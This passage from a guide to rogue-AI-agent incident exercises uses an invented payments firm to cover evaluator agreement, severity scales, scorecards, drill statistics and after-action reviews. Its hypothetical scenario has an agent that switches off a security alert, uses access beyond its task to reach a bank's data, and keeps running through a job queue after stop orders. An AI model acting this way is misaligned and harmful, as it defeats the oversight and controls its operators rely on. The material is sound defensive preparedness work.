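They agreed on 16 of 20 actions, or 80%. That sounds good, but both marked most actions as done, so they would often have agreed by luck. The engineer marked 85% as done and the manager 75%. If they had handed out those marks at random, they would have agreed on 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 of the actions, which is 67.5%. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this:

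(0.80 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675) = 0.38

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so 0.38 is mediocre. The problem is clearer in the raw table, where the evaluators agreed on only two of the six actions in which at least one of them saw a failure. This matters because the company most wants to know about failures.

For the four HSEEP ratings, weighted kappa counts a disagreement between P and U as worse than one between P and S. With only 20 items, kappa is a rough guide with or without weighting. It matters more that the evaluators rate everything separately before they talk, and that the planners keep the original ratings. If the evaluators confer first, the more senior one will probably decide the ratings and the agreement will look perfect.

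### Severity without an official scale

Responders also need to judge how serious the incident is, and evaluators need something to compare that judgment with. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organizations to establish severity scoring but leave the scores themselves to future work. They name two factors: what the agent did without instruction, and how much this affected internal or external systems. NIST's 2 November bulletin on its workshop report doesn't mention a severity scale among the key areas for future work. OpenAI is developing its own framework, in which bypassing another company's security controls is one behavior that may trigger escalation.

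Until there is a common scale, a company can write one from the agencies' two factors. This is an invented example for Brackwater:

| Level | What has happened | Who must know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something broke a limit, or nearly did, with no effect outside the task | The agent's owner and security, the same day |
| 2 | Something used access outside its task or switched off a control, and all effects are internal and reversible | The incident lead, within an hour |
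| 3 | The activity affected an outsider, or continued after an attempt to stop it | An executive and the outsider, within an hour |
| 4 | The harm is irreversible, or nobody can confirm that the activity has stopped | All of the above and the chief executive, at once |

Responders choose the highest level that fits. The table uses the word "something" because responders must rate the event before they know whether an agent, an intruder or a software fault caused it. The disabled alert at 02:10 makes the event a level 2, and the downloads from the bank at 03:20 raise it to level 3. Any effect on an outsider counts as level 3, however small the damage, so that a breach like the one at Australia's Medicare does not rank too low.

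The evaluator should score the team on the evidence it had at the time. A team that chose level 2 at 02:10 was right, even though the incident was already a level 3 by then.

### A scorecard for the payments company

The scorecard below shows invented results for Brackwater's first exercise and its stop drill. All times are in story time except the drill's. The writer added two harmless alerts about other agents to the original event list.

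| Item | Target | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal to notice | Incident open within 15 minutes of the first alert | 01:05 to 02:20 (75 min), of which the script fixed the first 65 | P |
| Notice to correct diagnosis | Before any restart | 02:20 to 09:50 (7 h 30 min). The analyst asked for the job records before the control team was due to release them | P |
| Alert to stop | Every maintenance agent halted by 06:00 | 02:10 to 06:40 (4 h 30 min). An order at 05:20 missed the queue | U |
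| Stop to verified containment | Independent check within 30 minutes | 06:40 to 07:05 (25 min) | P |
| Diagnosis to notification | Bank informed within one hour | 09:50 to 12:45 (2 h 55 min), and only after the bank called | U |
| Quality of the stopping decision | Decision and reasons on record by 05:30 | On record at 05:20. The incident lead had put the chance of a real incident at 30% since 03:30 | M |
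| Needless shutdowns | None without evidence | One of two harmless alerts led to a stop. The invoicing agent was idle for 40 minutes | Count only |
| Severity | Level 3 within an hour of the report on the bank downloads | Level 3 at 04:10, after an argument about whether statements count as harm | S |
| Restart | No restart until someone removes the cause | Refused, because the old script still held a password. Staff warned the merchants | P |
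| Live stop drill (real time) | All three copies halted within 20 minutes | The third copy was still working at minute 25 | U |

The decision to stop gets an M even though it met its deadline. For almost two hours, the incident lead's own estimate was 15 times the 2% threshold for a pause, but nobody paused the job or assigned an engineer to watch it. The evaluator should ask why. Perhaps the lead was thinking of a long stop, which has a 30% threshold, and overlooked the less disruptive pause.

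The bank got its answer 11 hours and 40 minutes after the downloads began, a delay the notification row alone doesn't show. Someone should have called the bank during the night, when the team knew about the downloads but not who was behind them.

The scorecard has no total. Four of the nine ratings are a P, and an average would let a quick containment check make up for the failure to call the bank. Executives will probably ask for a single number anyway, but it seems better to give them the three rows rated U.

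### Three clean drills prove little

Suppose Brackwater fixes the procedure after the failed drill and then passes three drills in a row. At 95% confidence, those three passes are compatible with any failure rate up to 63%, so they don't establish that the rate is zero. A procedure that failed 63% of the time would still pass three drills in a row about one time in 20, because 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is roughly 0.05.

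After *n* clean drills, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 26% after 10 drills and 14% after 20. Brackwater needs 59 clean drills in a row to get it below 5%.

No company will run 59 functional exercises, but one small drill a week with a harmless program would reach 59 in a little over a year, and software could run some of the checks every night. The calculation assumes that every drill has the same chance of failing and that the results are independent. If the same engineer runs all 59 on Tuesday afternoons, the results reveal little about how the response would go on a weekend. A major change to the login system may mean starting the count again.

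A single failure is often more informative than a single success. Brackwater's engineers found the cause of their failure after one drill, which is enough to justify fixing it even without a confidence interval.

Having few measurements also makes it hard to compare response times. The utility's three isolation times differed by a factor of ten within one test. If Brackwater's stop takes 20 minutes in spring and 10 in autumn, the improvement may be real, or the engineer may have been at her desk the second time.

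### Repeating a scenario

Even a large improvement can mislead if the team has seen the scenario before. Suppose Brackwater runs its migration exercise three times with the same people, and the time from alert to stop falls from 95 minutes to 60 and then to 20. The team would appear almost five times as fast, but some of that gain could come from remembering the scenario.

Some of that is genuine, because people now know where the stop command is and whom to call. But they also remember that the agent was the cause, that the database bulletin is a false lead, and that the queue has to stop too, none of which they would know in a real incident.

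To separate the two effects, the control team can run a new but comparable scenario. Suppose the same responders need 70 minutes when they face an agent that is reordering card terminals. They took 95 minutes in the first exercise, so 25 minutes of their apparent improvement carried over to a new problem. The other 50 minutes probably came from already knowing the scenario.

This only works if the new scenario is about as hard as the old one. The planners can match the number of decisions, the point at which the evidence first identifies the cause, and the cost of stopping. They can also try both scenarios on colleagues who won't take part. If there are two shifts, it helps to swap the order:

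| Shift | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Night | Migration, 95 min | Card terminals, 70 min |
| Day | Card terminals, 90 min | Migration, 65 min |

Both shifts gained 25 minutes, whichever scenario came first, so it is unlikely that one scenario was easier. This comparison requires that the shifts not discuss the exercise between scenarios, which may be the hardest condition to meet.

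Repeating an exercise is still useful. An engineer should run the same stop procedure until it becomes routine, and a repeated scenario lets a team try a different decision. But the company shouldn't present the third run of a scenario as a measurement of readiness.

*Train as you fight* (West and Gologorsky, 2026), a commentary in CyberScoop, proposes a measure that avoids the worst of this problem. Leaders would track the same skills across comparable exercises instead of counting certificates and completed courses. In the commentary's example, an analyst completes a technical lab with 50% accuracy in four hours on day 1, then a comparable lab with 75% accuracy in three hours on day 25.

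Using a comparable lab instead of repeating the same one is the right idea, as is recording accuracy alongside speed, which would reveal whether an analyst was rushing and making mistakes. But the example is an illustration with one person and two results, and it doesn't explain how to establish that the labs are equally hard. If each lab had 20 questions, the score rose from 10 right answers to 15, and an analyst whose skill hadn't changed would improve that much by chance a little under one time in ten. The analyst may also have spent part of day 1 learning the lab software. An unscored warm-up would remove most of that effect, and testing several analysts with the labs in different orders would address much of the remaining uncertainty.

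West and Gologorsky acknowledge that technical skill is only one part of readiness, because analysts must also coordinate and make decisions under pressure. This is a serious limit for a rogue-agent exercise. The analyst at Brackwater could have scored 100% in a lab on reading job records, and the company still would not have called the bank until 12:45.

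## Reviewing the exercise and fixing what it found

Brackwater's scorecard shows that the bank waited until 12:45 for an answer, but not why nobody called the bank during the night. The participants have to work that out in an after-action review, a structured discussion of what was meant to happen, what happened, why, and what to change.

### How the US Army replaced the lecture

Until the 1970s, US Army exercises ended with a critique, in which the senior umpire lectured the troops on their mistakes. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) describes how umpires decided the outcome of a mock assault by weighing factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Soldiers resented the critique and often didn't believe it, because it was largely one officer's opinion.

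The new method borrowed from the historian S. L. A. Marshall, who gathered soldiers right after Second World War battles and had them go through the fighting together. Other historians have since challenged some of his best-known claims, so a frank group discussion doesn't guarantee an accurate account. The Army also improved its records. From 1973, some infantry squads trained with telescopes on their rifles and numbers on their helmets. A soldier "shot" an opponent by reading the number, firing a blank and reporting the number to a controller. In early trials of such systems, soldiers began meeting without being told to, to piece together what had happened.

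In an after-action review, as described in the U.S. Army's *FM 7-0, Training* (2021), participants go over what was supposed to happen, establish what did happen, decide what was right or wrong with it, and work out how to do the task differently next time. Garvin (2000), in *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*, notes that the method spread slowly even within the Army, though it is now standard procedure there. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) announces a separate circular on reviews, with a chapter on following them up.

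The facilitator asks open questions and mostly stays out of the discussion. "What did you know at 03:30?" is better than "Did you consider stopping the agent?", which invites a defensive yes. The facilitator doesn't tell participants what was good or bad, and leaves at the end so they can talk in private. Salter and Klein conclude in *After Action Reviews* that leading a discussion instead of lecturing is a skill people must develop in training and practice.

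A participant's rank shouldn't decide whose account of events the group accepts. The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (2013) has the facilitator announce at the start that nobody has all the answers, whatever their rank or strength of personality. If Brackwater's head of operations remembers ordering a stop to "everything" at 05:20 but the evaluator wrote down "stop the ledger agent", the group should go by the note. Rank still matters when choosing outside observers. The Army wants them to be at least equal in rank to the leader they assess, but prefers experience if it can't have both.

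In a formal review, the commander of the opposing force explains its plan. For Brackwater, the red team would reveal that the agent treated the ledger alert as an obstacle to finishing on time, which no participant could have known for certain.

Records are most useful when people can take them in quickly. Morrison and Meliza give the example of watching a 15-minute replay to learn that only two of four tanks had fired, which a table would have shown at once. Likewise, a one-page timeline is better than an hour of scrolling through an agent's logs.

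#### The hot wash and the written report

The discussion right after play, often called a hot wash, takes perhaps 15 minutes. People say what surprised or confused them while they still remember it, and they leave the causes for the review, which needs the evaluators' combined notes. The Army holds reviews during or immediately after training, but a company that has to match logs from several systems may do better to wait a day or two.

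The written report is for people who weren't there. Under Army doctrine, commanders should give failures and their remedies as much attention as successes. "AAR" can stand for either "after-action review" or "after-action report", so a company can easily produce the document and skip the discussion.

### What the research on reviews supports

*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples from 31 studies of these reviews, which many researchers call debriefs. People and teams that debriefed outperformed those that didn't by 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three unusually large results.

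The 25% improvement reported as the main result refers to percentile points. An effect size of 0.67 would move an average team from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. It doesn't mean that Brackwater would stop its agents 25% faster.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) pooled 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a larger effect of 0.79. According to *After-Action Reviews* (QIC-WD, 2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, the meta-analysis also counted attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence as outcomes. The larger effect therefore doesn't show that reviews improve performance more than the earlier study suggested.

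The two analyses agree less about what makes a review work:

| Feature | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the review to the team or the individual | Effect of team reviews is 1.20 on team performance and 0.41 on individual performance, but 0.55 and 0.41 without outliers | Consistently helps |
| Video or other objective records | Little difference: 0.66 with them, 0.62 without | Consistently help |
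| A facilitator | 0.75 with one, 0.25 without, but only two samples had none | Team reviews work best when the team leads them |
| A fixed structure | Probably helps, but the studies included too few loose reviews to tell | Helps in the military, makes little difference in healthcare |

In *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, a small randomized trial from 2026, teamwork improved by similar amounts in both groups, although participants with a facilitator rated their debrief as more effective. No group went without a debrief, so practice alone might explain the improvement. The trial doesn't settle whether a facilitator helps. A sensible compromise for a company is a facilitator who brings the timeline and asks questions but lets the team reach its own conclusions.

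It is less clear how far these results apply to whole organizations. Only six of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's samples came from real work instead of simulations, though the average effect in those six was still 0.56. The average team had about five members, and the average debrief lasted 18 minutes. Five people can agree to communicate better and do so in the next scenario, but they can't change who is allowed to stop a payments job if the executive who decides that isn't at the debrief.

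Reviews also tend to end before people agree on what to change. In *Teamwork Training With a Multiplayer Game in Health Care* (2022), experienced staff could usually identify the causes of good and poor teamwork, but rarely made concrete agreements for the next scenario. *The Relative Effects of Design Thinking Versus After-Action Review on Team Performance* (Chen, Vashdi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in a manufacturing company. Teams using design thinking, a problem-solving method, improved more over six months. The study covered one company, and its production teams weren't responding to emergencies, but the result is a reason to spend a good part of the review designing and trying out a fix.

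### Why the on-call engineer did not stop the agent

Brackwater's review starts with a line from an evaluator's notes: "The on-call engineer did not stop the agent." The line is true but doesn't explain why she didn't, so the facilitator asks everyone to help fill in a timeline of who knew what. Without that explanation, the obvious remedy would be to tell her to be more decisive.

| Story time | What the engineer knew or believed | What others knew or believed |
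|---|---|---|
| 02:30 | The alert had been off without a change request, and a supplier's bulletin suggested a software fault | Nobody had yet seen the report on the bank downloads |
| 03:30 | The alert was back on and the job looked normal | The security analyst knew about 140 downloads from the bank. The incident lead put the chance of a real incident at 30% |
| 04:05 | Any pause would delay Friday's payouts | The agent's owner knew that the job had eight spare hours |
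| 05:20 | She had an order to halt the ledger agent | The head of operations believed that this would end the job |

Waiting was reasonable given only the information in the middle column. The engineer had a harmless explanation, saw no sign of damage, and believed that pausing would leave shop workers without their wages. Under company policy, only the head of operations could decide to stop a payments job, and she didn't want to wake him over what might be a supplier's fault.

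She had also assumed that the incident lead would tell her if the job needed to stop. The lead says he assumed she would pause it if she saw anything wrong, because she was watching it. The only stop he had considered was one long enough to delay the payouts, and at his estimate of 30%, that was no better or worse than letting the job run. The policy didn't mention short pauses, and nobody suggested one.

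The facilitator then asks the other engineers on the rota whether they would have paused the job. Most say no. Replacing or retraining one engineer would therefore not fix the problem, and the group proposes a change in decision rights:

- The on-call engineer may pause any maintenance agent and its queue for up to four hours without asking anyone.
- She must tell the agent's owner, the incident lead and the head of operations within 15 minutes.
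- Only the head of operations may extend the pause or end it early, and must record the reason.
- Nobody may criticize a pause in a performance review if the engineer recorded a sensible reason at the time.

The executives have to accept the cost of pausing harmless jobs. If engineers pause three a year at $40,000 each, the company will spend $120,000 on unnecessary pauses. That seems acceptable when one runaway agent could cost $2 million, but the executives should debate it before the first false alarm.

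The group also checks whether the new rule would have helped. A pause at 03:30 would have stopped the work three hours and ten minutes earlier than the team did. The eight spare hours would then have run out at 11:30. The team identified the cause at 09:50, so the payouts would still have been late if repairs had taken more than an hour and 40 minutes.

### One owner, one date and one retest

An improvement plan lists the corrective actions that follow from the findings. HSEEP's version assigns each action to a responsible organization, with start and completion dates. Even a volunteer squadron of the Civil Air Patrol tells its members to name a person and a deadline for every action. Fewer plans include a retest, and OpenAI's changes to its response process don't commit it to one.

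Brackwater's plan could look like this, with deadlines counted from the day of the review. The real version would give the owners' names.

| Finding | Fix | Owner | Deadline | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on duty could pause the job | The new pause rule | Head of operations | 2 weeks | A different engineer gets an ambiguous alert at night and has to decide alone |
| The stop missed the queue | One command that halts every maintenance agent and the queue | Platform manager | 4 weeks | In a drill, no copy takes a new job after the command |
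| Disabling an account left sessions open | A command that ends all of an agent's sessions | Login system manager | 3 weeks | A drill with a copy that ignores the exit command |
| Nobody called the bank at night | The incident lead warns an affected company within an hour, even if the cause is unknown | General counsel | 4 weeks | A short exercise with another partner and a different cause |
| The emergency number was out of date | A correct number and a monthly check | Partnerships manager | 1 week | The bank calls it one night without warning |

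Each finding has one owner because two owners can each wait for the other to act, as the engineer and the incident lead did. The owner needs the authority and budget to make the change. If the general counsel has no authority over the incident lead, the fourth finding should go to someone who does.

A finding should stay open until the retest succeeds. Otherwise the login system manager could close the third finding by editing a document, and the company wouldn't find out whether the new command works until the next incident. The Army tells leaders not to delay retraining and, if they must, to make clear to the unit that it didn't meet the standard. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, suggests checking the action plan four to six weeks after the final review of a big exercise. One successful retest isn't enough for skills that people rarely use. Muñoz (2022) recommends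 that trainers who use after-action reviews take extra steps to help people retain skills long term.

Some findings aren't worth fixing. If replacing the login system would cost more than the risk justifies, it is more honest for an executive to accept the risk in writing and set a date to reconsider it than to leave the fix marked "in progress" for years.

Published completion rates are rare, and the few that exist are low. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that FEMA had completed after-action reviews for only 29% of the disasters declared since January 2017, so most of those disasters had not yet led to an agreed list of fixes. More than three years after a major pandemic exercise, the British government had completed eight of the 22 lessons from it. These figures don't establish a typical rate for companies, which seldom publish their own.

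### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, 13 months before Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans, about 300 federal, state and local officials met in Baton Rouge to plan for an imaginary hurricane called Pam. In the scenario, the storm flooded the city and forced more than a million people to evacuate, and the planners expected some 60,000 deaths.

When Hurricane Katrina struck, the plan from the exercise was still a draft. FEMA had postponed follow-up workshops, partly for lack of travel money, and some took place only weeks before the storm. Officials knew that around 100,000 residents had no car. Louisiana's transportation department had accepted responsibility for arranging evacuation transport in the spring of 2005, but a Senate committee's 2006 report, *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared*, found that it had done nothing to prepare. Nobody had checked on the department's progress or tested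 whether buses would arrive.

The exercise helped in part. Medical staff used the draft plan to set up an emergency treatment center at Louisiana State University, and rescuers followed its idea of taking people by boat to the nearest high ground. But many survivors were then stranded on highway overpasses because nobody had arranged enough transport to take them farther. The evacuation by car went fairly well, but mostly because the state had revised its traffic plan within a year of the huge traffic jams caused by Hurricane Ivan in September 2004.

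The House committee that investigated Katrina concluded that officials had only partly implemented the lessons of Pam. The Senate committee was harsher and blamed leaders for neglecting to prepare for a disaster they had been warned about. Even a finished plan might not have prevented most of the deaths, because the levees also failed in ways that no evacuation plan could have fixed.

### Exercise Cygnus

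In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day test of Britain's response to a severe flu pandemic. Public Health England ran it for the Department of Health. Its report concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Among other things, it called for ways to expand social care in an emergency. The government didn't publish the report until October 2020, after newspapers obtained a copy.

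Covid-19 reached Britain a little over three years after the exercise. By then, some of the preparations had stopped because the government had moved staff to planning for a no-deal Brexit. These officials had another emergency to prepare for, whereas the Louisiana transportation department simply neglected the work. A company that launches a new product halfway through its improvement plan will face the same pressure to reassign staff.

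Defenders of the government replied that Cygnus was about flu, not a coronavirus, and that the follow-up work had been useful. For example, the emergency legislation that officials drafted after the exercise gave them a head start on the Coronavirus Act of March 2020.

An improvement plan can only fix problems that the exercise could reveal. In its first report, in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had failed to act properly on lessons from past exercises. But acting on all 22 lessons from Cygnus would still have left a large gap, because the exercise began with the virus already widespread. Participants planned how to cope with mass illness and death, and didn't test whether they could have stopped the spread.

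### Blame, lawyers and staff turnover

People become defensive and share less when they expect punishment, so Tannenbaum and Cerasoli count a discussion as a debrief only if its main purpose is learning. The Army advises saying "the platoon leader" instead of using a name, but this doesn't help much at Brackwater, where everybody knows who was on call that night. The person on call would be better protected by a written promise from her manager that the exercise won't affect her appraisal.

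Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of hospital nursing units found that units with more open leadership reported more medication errors, apparently because nurses felt safe discussing them. If Brackwater's second exercise produces more findings than its first, executives should therefore consider whether people have become more honest, as well as whether the response has become worse.

People often object that a review without blame lets everyone off, which is a fair concern if nothing happens afterwards. Executives can address it by being lenient about mistakes made during the exercise but strict about missed deadlines in the improvement plan. They can withhold that leniency from anyone who falsified a record.

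Lawyers worry that a written finding could end up in court. Suppose Brackwater reports in March that its stop command misses some agents. If it does nothing about the problem and loses a bank's data in June, the bank's lawyers could use the report to show that Brackwater knew. Having a lawyer commission the report may not keep it secret. In 2020, a US federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. Capital One's outside lawyers had requested the report, but the court found that the company would have wanted a similar one for business reasons. In 2015, however, a court let Target withhold most of the material from an investigation it had run for its lawyers alongside its ordinary one.

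Both cases concerned real breaches. An exercise report is probably harder to protect from disclosure, since its main purpose is to improve the business and no lawsuit is expected. Laws differ between countries, so the company needs its own legal advice. Writing nothing down is still a poor defense, because participants can testify about what they learned and the next team will repeat the mistake. It is safer to record facts without speculation or words like "reckless", keep legal advice in a separate document, and fix the problem. A dated retest is useful evidence that the company acted.

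Staff turnover causes slower failures. If the platform manager leaves in week three, the stop command may never get built, so each action should pass to a named successor on the owner's last day. Under Army doctrine, the unit keeps its after-action reports and its leaders review them periodically. A company can go further and have new on-call engineers run the retests, which teaches them the procedure and shows whether it works for someone who wasn't in the original exercise.

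### Sharing findings with outsiders

The main reason to share findings is that other companies probably have the same faults. If disabling an account leaves sessions open in Brackwater's login system, every customer of the system's supplier may have the same problem. Outside readers can also notice if nothing changes. The UK inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of each civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six, except where national security prevents it.

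Aviation shows that sharing can work without naming anyone. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near-misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, removed identifying details, and published the lessons. People who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. A company that publishes embarrassing exercise results has no such protection, so it has much less reason to be open.

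There are also good reasons to keep the report secret. Attackers could learn from a detailed report which controls fail and how long responders take to notice. Agents that can search the web might find it too, though it is hard to say how much that would add to the risk. Participants may speak less freely if they expect outsiders to read the report, and customers may avoid a company that publishes its failures when its competitors don't.

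These objections mostly concern timing and detail, so different readers can get different versions. Brackwater should give the bank a working emergency number the same day and tell the login system's supplier about the open sessions without waiting for a fix. Once the retests succeed, it can give other payment companies an account without names, including what went wrong and what fixed it. It should keep the event list private because it may want to reuse parts.

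## Judging whether an exercise was informative

An exercise is informative only if it could have had a different result, and if that result would have changed what someone believes or does. Without the independent check, Brackwater's stop drill would have passed whether or not the procedure worked.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, turns the first half of this test into arithmetic. Suppose an executive is 80% sure that the stop procedure works. The planners think a team would pass a demanding exercise 90% of the time if the procedure works, since a tired engineer can still fumble it, and 30% of the time if it doesn't, since people sometimes improvise well. After a pass, the executive's confidence should be

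(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.72 / 0.78 = 92%.

After a failure, it should be

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.08 / 0.22 = 36%.

Now suppose the exercise is staged. Everyone has seen the event list, and the facilitator helps whenever the team gets stuck, so the team passes 98% of the time if the procedure works and 95% of the time if it doesn't.

| | Demanding exercise | Staged exercise |
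|---|---|---|
| Confidence beforehand | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the team fails | 22% | 2.6% |
| Confidence after a pass | 92% | 80% |
| Confidence after a failure | 36% | 62% |

How much a pass should raise confidence depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, which is 3 for the demanding exercise and 1.03 for the staged one. Even ten independent passes on the staged exercise would raise confidence only to 85%, less than one pass on the demanding exercise would.

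An impossible exercise is just as useless. If the agent can get around every countermeasure, a team might pass 5% of the time with a working procedure and 2% with a broken one. A failure then barely changes the executive's confidence that the procedure works, leaving it at just under 80%.

The second half of the test is whether the result could change a decision. Suppose rebuilding the procedure would cost $200,000, and a faulty one would cost Brackwater an average of $500,000 over the coming year. Rebuilding is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 40%. The chance is now 20%, so without an exercise the company would leave the procedure alone and accept an expected loss of $100,000. A failure in the demanding exercise raises the chance of a fault to 64%, so the company would rebuild. Its expected cost with the exercise is 0.06 × $500,000 for faults the exercise misses, plus 0.22 ×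 $200,000 for rebuilding, or $74,000. The exercise is therefore worth up to $26,000 as a test. The staged exercise is worth nothing as a test, because even a failure would leave the chance of a fault at 38%, and the company still wouldn't rebuild.

The pass rates are guesses, and the hardest to guess is how often a team would pass with a broken procedure. Planners can get some idea by breaking the procedure on purpose in a trial run on an isolated copy of the system. For example, the control team could secretly remove the command that ends an agent's sessions and see whether the exercise exposes the fault. If it doesn't, a later pass will be weak evidence that the procedure works.

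### What games can and cannot show

Wargamers have argued about this problem for decades. In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) attribute the power of games to "synthetic experience". Players make decisions and live with the consequences, so a game affects them more like a real event than a book or a briefing would. But Perla and McGrady call the record uneven. They credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific, but doubt that the Hurricane Pam exercise helped FEMA respond to Katrina.

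A vivid game can also convince people of something false. In June 2001, former senior officials played Dark Winter, which simulated a smallpox attack in which each infected person infected ten others. Perla and McGrady think this rate was much too high and made the epidemic practically unstoppable. Sam Nunn, a former senator who played the president, told Congress afterwards that the game had convinced him the country was unprepared. He may have been right, but the players' desperation resulted largely from the infection rate the designers had chosen. Executives who watch an all-powerful agent defeat their security team could be misled in the same way.

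Perla and McGrady also warn of a "sanitary fantasy", a scenario in which nobody misbehaves and nothing shameful happens. Planners at Brackwater would probably either not think of an engineer who deletes a log to hide his own mistake or leave him out to avoid offense. A red team that can act freely reduces this problem, but its members overlook many of the same things as the rest of the company.

Rubel (2006), who ran the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative" in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*. A game can reveal possibilities and likely causes, but it can't prove or predict anything. Rubel makes an exception, important for rogue-agent exercises, for games about command and control. The enemy is simulated, but the orders, messages and misunderstandings are real, so analysts can treat these much like experimental data. At Brackwater,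 the agent was invented, but the incident lead and the on-call engineer really did wait for each other, so the company can be fairly confident about that finding. It should be less confident that a pause at 03:30 would have saved Friday's payouts, because that depends on how an imaginary agent and an imaginary repair would have gone.

Some facts that players discover in a game are also true outside it. Rubel gives the example of a state emergency agency that learned it had to formally request federal help instead of waiting for it. Brackwater's discovery that sessions stay open after someone disables an account is another example.

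Players also tend to be bolder in games than in real life, according to Rubel, partly because no lives are at stake and they don't have to plan for what happens after the game. In a rogue-agent exercise, this probably makes people quicker to stop an agent, since stopping it won't actually delay anyone's wages. Being slow to stop the agent is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than being quick is of readiness.

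#### The case for experiments

In *The Obstacles on the Road to Better Analytical Wargaming*, Compton (2019), an analyst in the US defense secretary's office, criticizes million-dollar games for conclusions such as "Cyber will be very important in future warfights". Participants come away enthusiastic, but when pressed can hardly name an insight that most of them didn't already have. A company can check its own exercises for this problem by asking each participant, a week later, to name one thing they now believe that they didn't believe before.

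Compton's department instead ran 20 to 30 games with strict rules in a six-month study and used models to check the assumptions. He says the results influenced major defense programs, but this is his own account of his department's method. A reply in War on the Rocks, which also published his article, argued that better games matter less than combining games with analysis, exercises, experiments and assessments of the real world.

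Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, object that most wargames are played only once, so there is nothing to compare the result with. If a team stops the agent quickly under a new rule, the reason may be the rule or the team's skill. Goldblum and Reddie recommend randomly assigning players to games that differ in only one respect. Their own nuclear wargame, which varied the weapons available to players, gave some support to the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely.

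Brackwater could test its four-hour pause rule this way by having half of its teams play under the old policy and half under the new one. It doesn't have enough on-call teams to get a clear answer, though an industry group might. The objection doesn't apply to everything a company wants to learn. Goldblum and Reddie accept single games for teaching and for exploring a problem, and a company doesn't need a control group to see that a stop command missed the job queue.

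#### Results that nobody wanted to hear

Even a well-designed game is wasted if the sponsor ignores its results. Rubel calls unwelcome results "whispers" and gives an example from the Japanese navy's game before the Battle of Midway in 1942. During the game, the umpires brought back an aircraft carrier that American bombers had sunk. Rubel defends this decision, which historians often cite as self-deception, because a lucky dice roll had produced a very improbable hit. He is more troubled that the planners seem to have ignored someone who asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was raiding Midway. They didn't order more searches in that area.

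Rubel proposes having disinterested people analyze the game and report directly to the head of the organization, without its staff filtering the results. He doesn't think hiring contractors solves the problem, because their hope for more work gives them a reason to tell sponsors what they want to hear.

### Plans that exist to reassure

Some organizations may not want an informative exercise. The sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for recovering from nuclear war, evacuating people after reactor meltdowns and cleaning up huge oil spills. In *Mission Improbable*, he calls many of them "fantasy documents", plans that have no chance of working but serve as symbols of control. Grist (2010), which interviewed Clarke about BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, reported that he would apply the term to most corporate contingency plans. According to an abstract quoted in Hudson's *Fantasy documents*,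 Thomas Birkland later extended the idea to reports on lessons learned. Birkland argues that such reports often exist to prove that someone in authority has done something, and have little to do with a disaster's real causes.

A plan to "halt all agents immediately" is what Clarke calls a fantasy document if nobody knows how many agents there are. A staged exercise makes the problem worse, because the company can then say it has tested the plan. But Clarke wrote about disasters that nobody can rehearse at full scale, such as nuclear evacuations. A company can try its stop procedure on a harmless program right away, so it has less excuse for an untested plan than the planners of those evacuations did.

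Eriksson and McConnell, in *Contingency planning for crisis management*, reply that people expect too much of planning. An organization can respond badly with a good plan or well with a bad one, because many other things influence a crisis and planners can anticipate only some of them. On this view, one bad response is weak evidence that a plan was a fantasy.

Exercises can also be worthwhile without testing anything. Rubel notes that organizations use games to win support for a concept and to get to know each other. An engineer who has met the bank's security manager will probably call them sooner at 3 a.m., and one who has walked through the pause rule will be quicker to use it. Justified reassurance can also help, since people who are confident they have the authority to stop an agent are less likely to wait for permission.

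These benefits don't depend on an uncertain result, so a scripted walk-through can be worth the money. It becomes a problem when a manager reports it to the board as proof of readiness. It can also make participants overconfident, as lifelike manikins did with medical students. The simplest precaution is to decide before the exercise whether it is training or a test, and to write that on the first page of the report.

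### Do exercises improve real responses?

Most of the evidence on whether exercises work comes from hospitals and public health agencies, which run them often and sometimes publish the results. Researchers usually sort this evidence into four levels: whether participants liked the exercise, whether they learned anything, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether the results of a real response improved. A company cares most about the last two, which have the least evidence.

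*What is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 86 studies, three-quarters of them from the United States. Participants commonly felt better prepared and understood their roles better, and organizations found gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at long-term effects or real emergencies. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) screened 5,488 articles and found 20 suitable studies of full-scale exercises, none of them an experiment. Only one measured what responders did and what happened to patients in a later incident, a school shooting in Colorado six months after an exercise.

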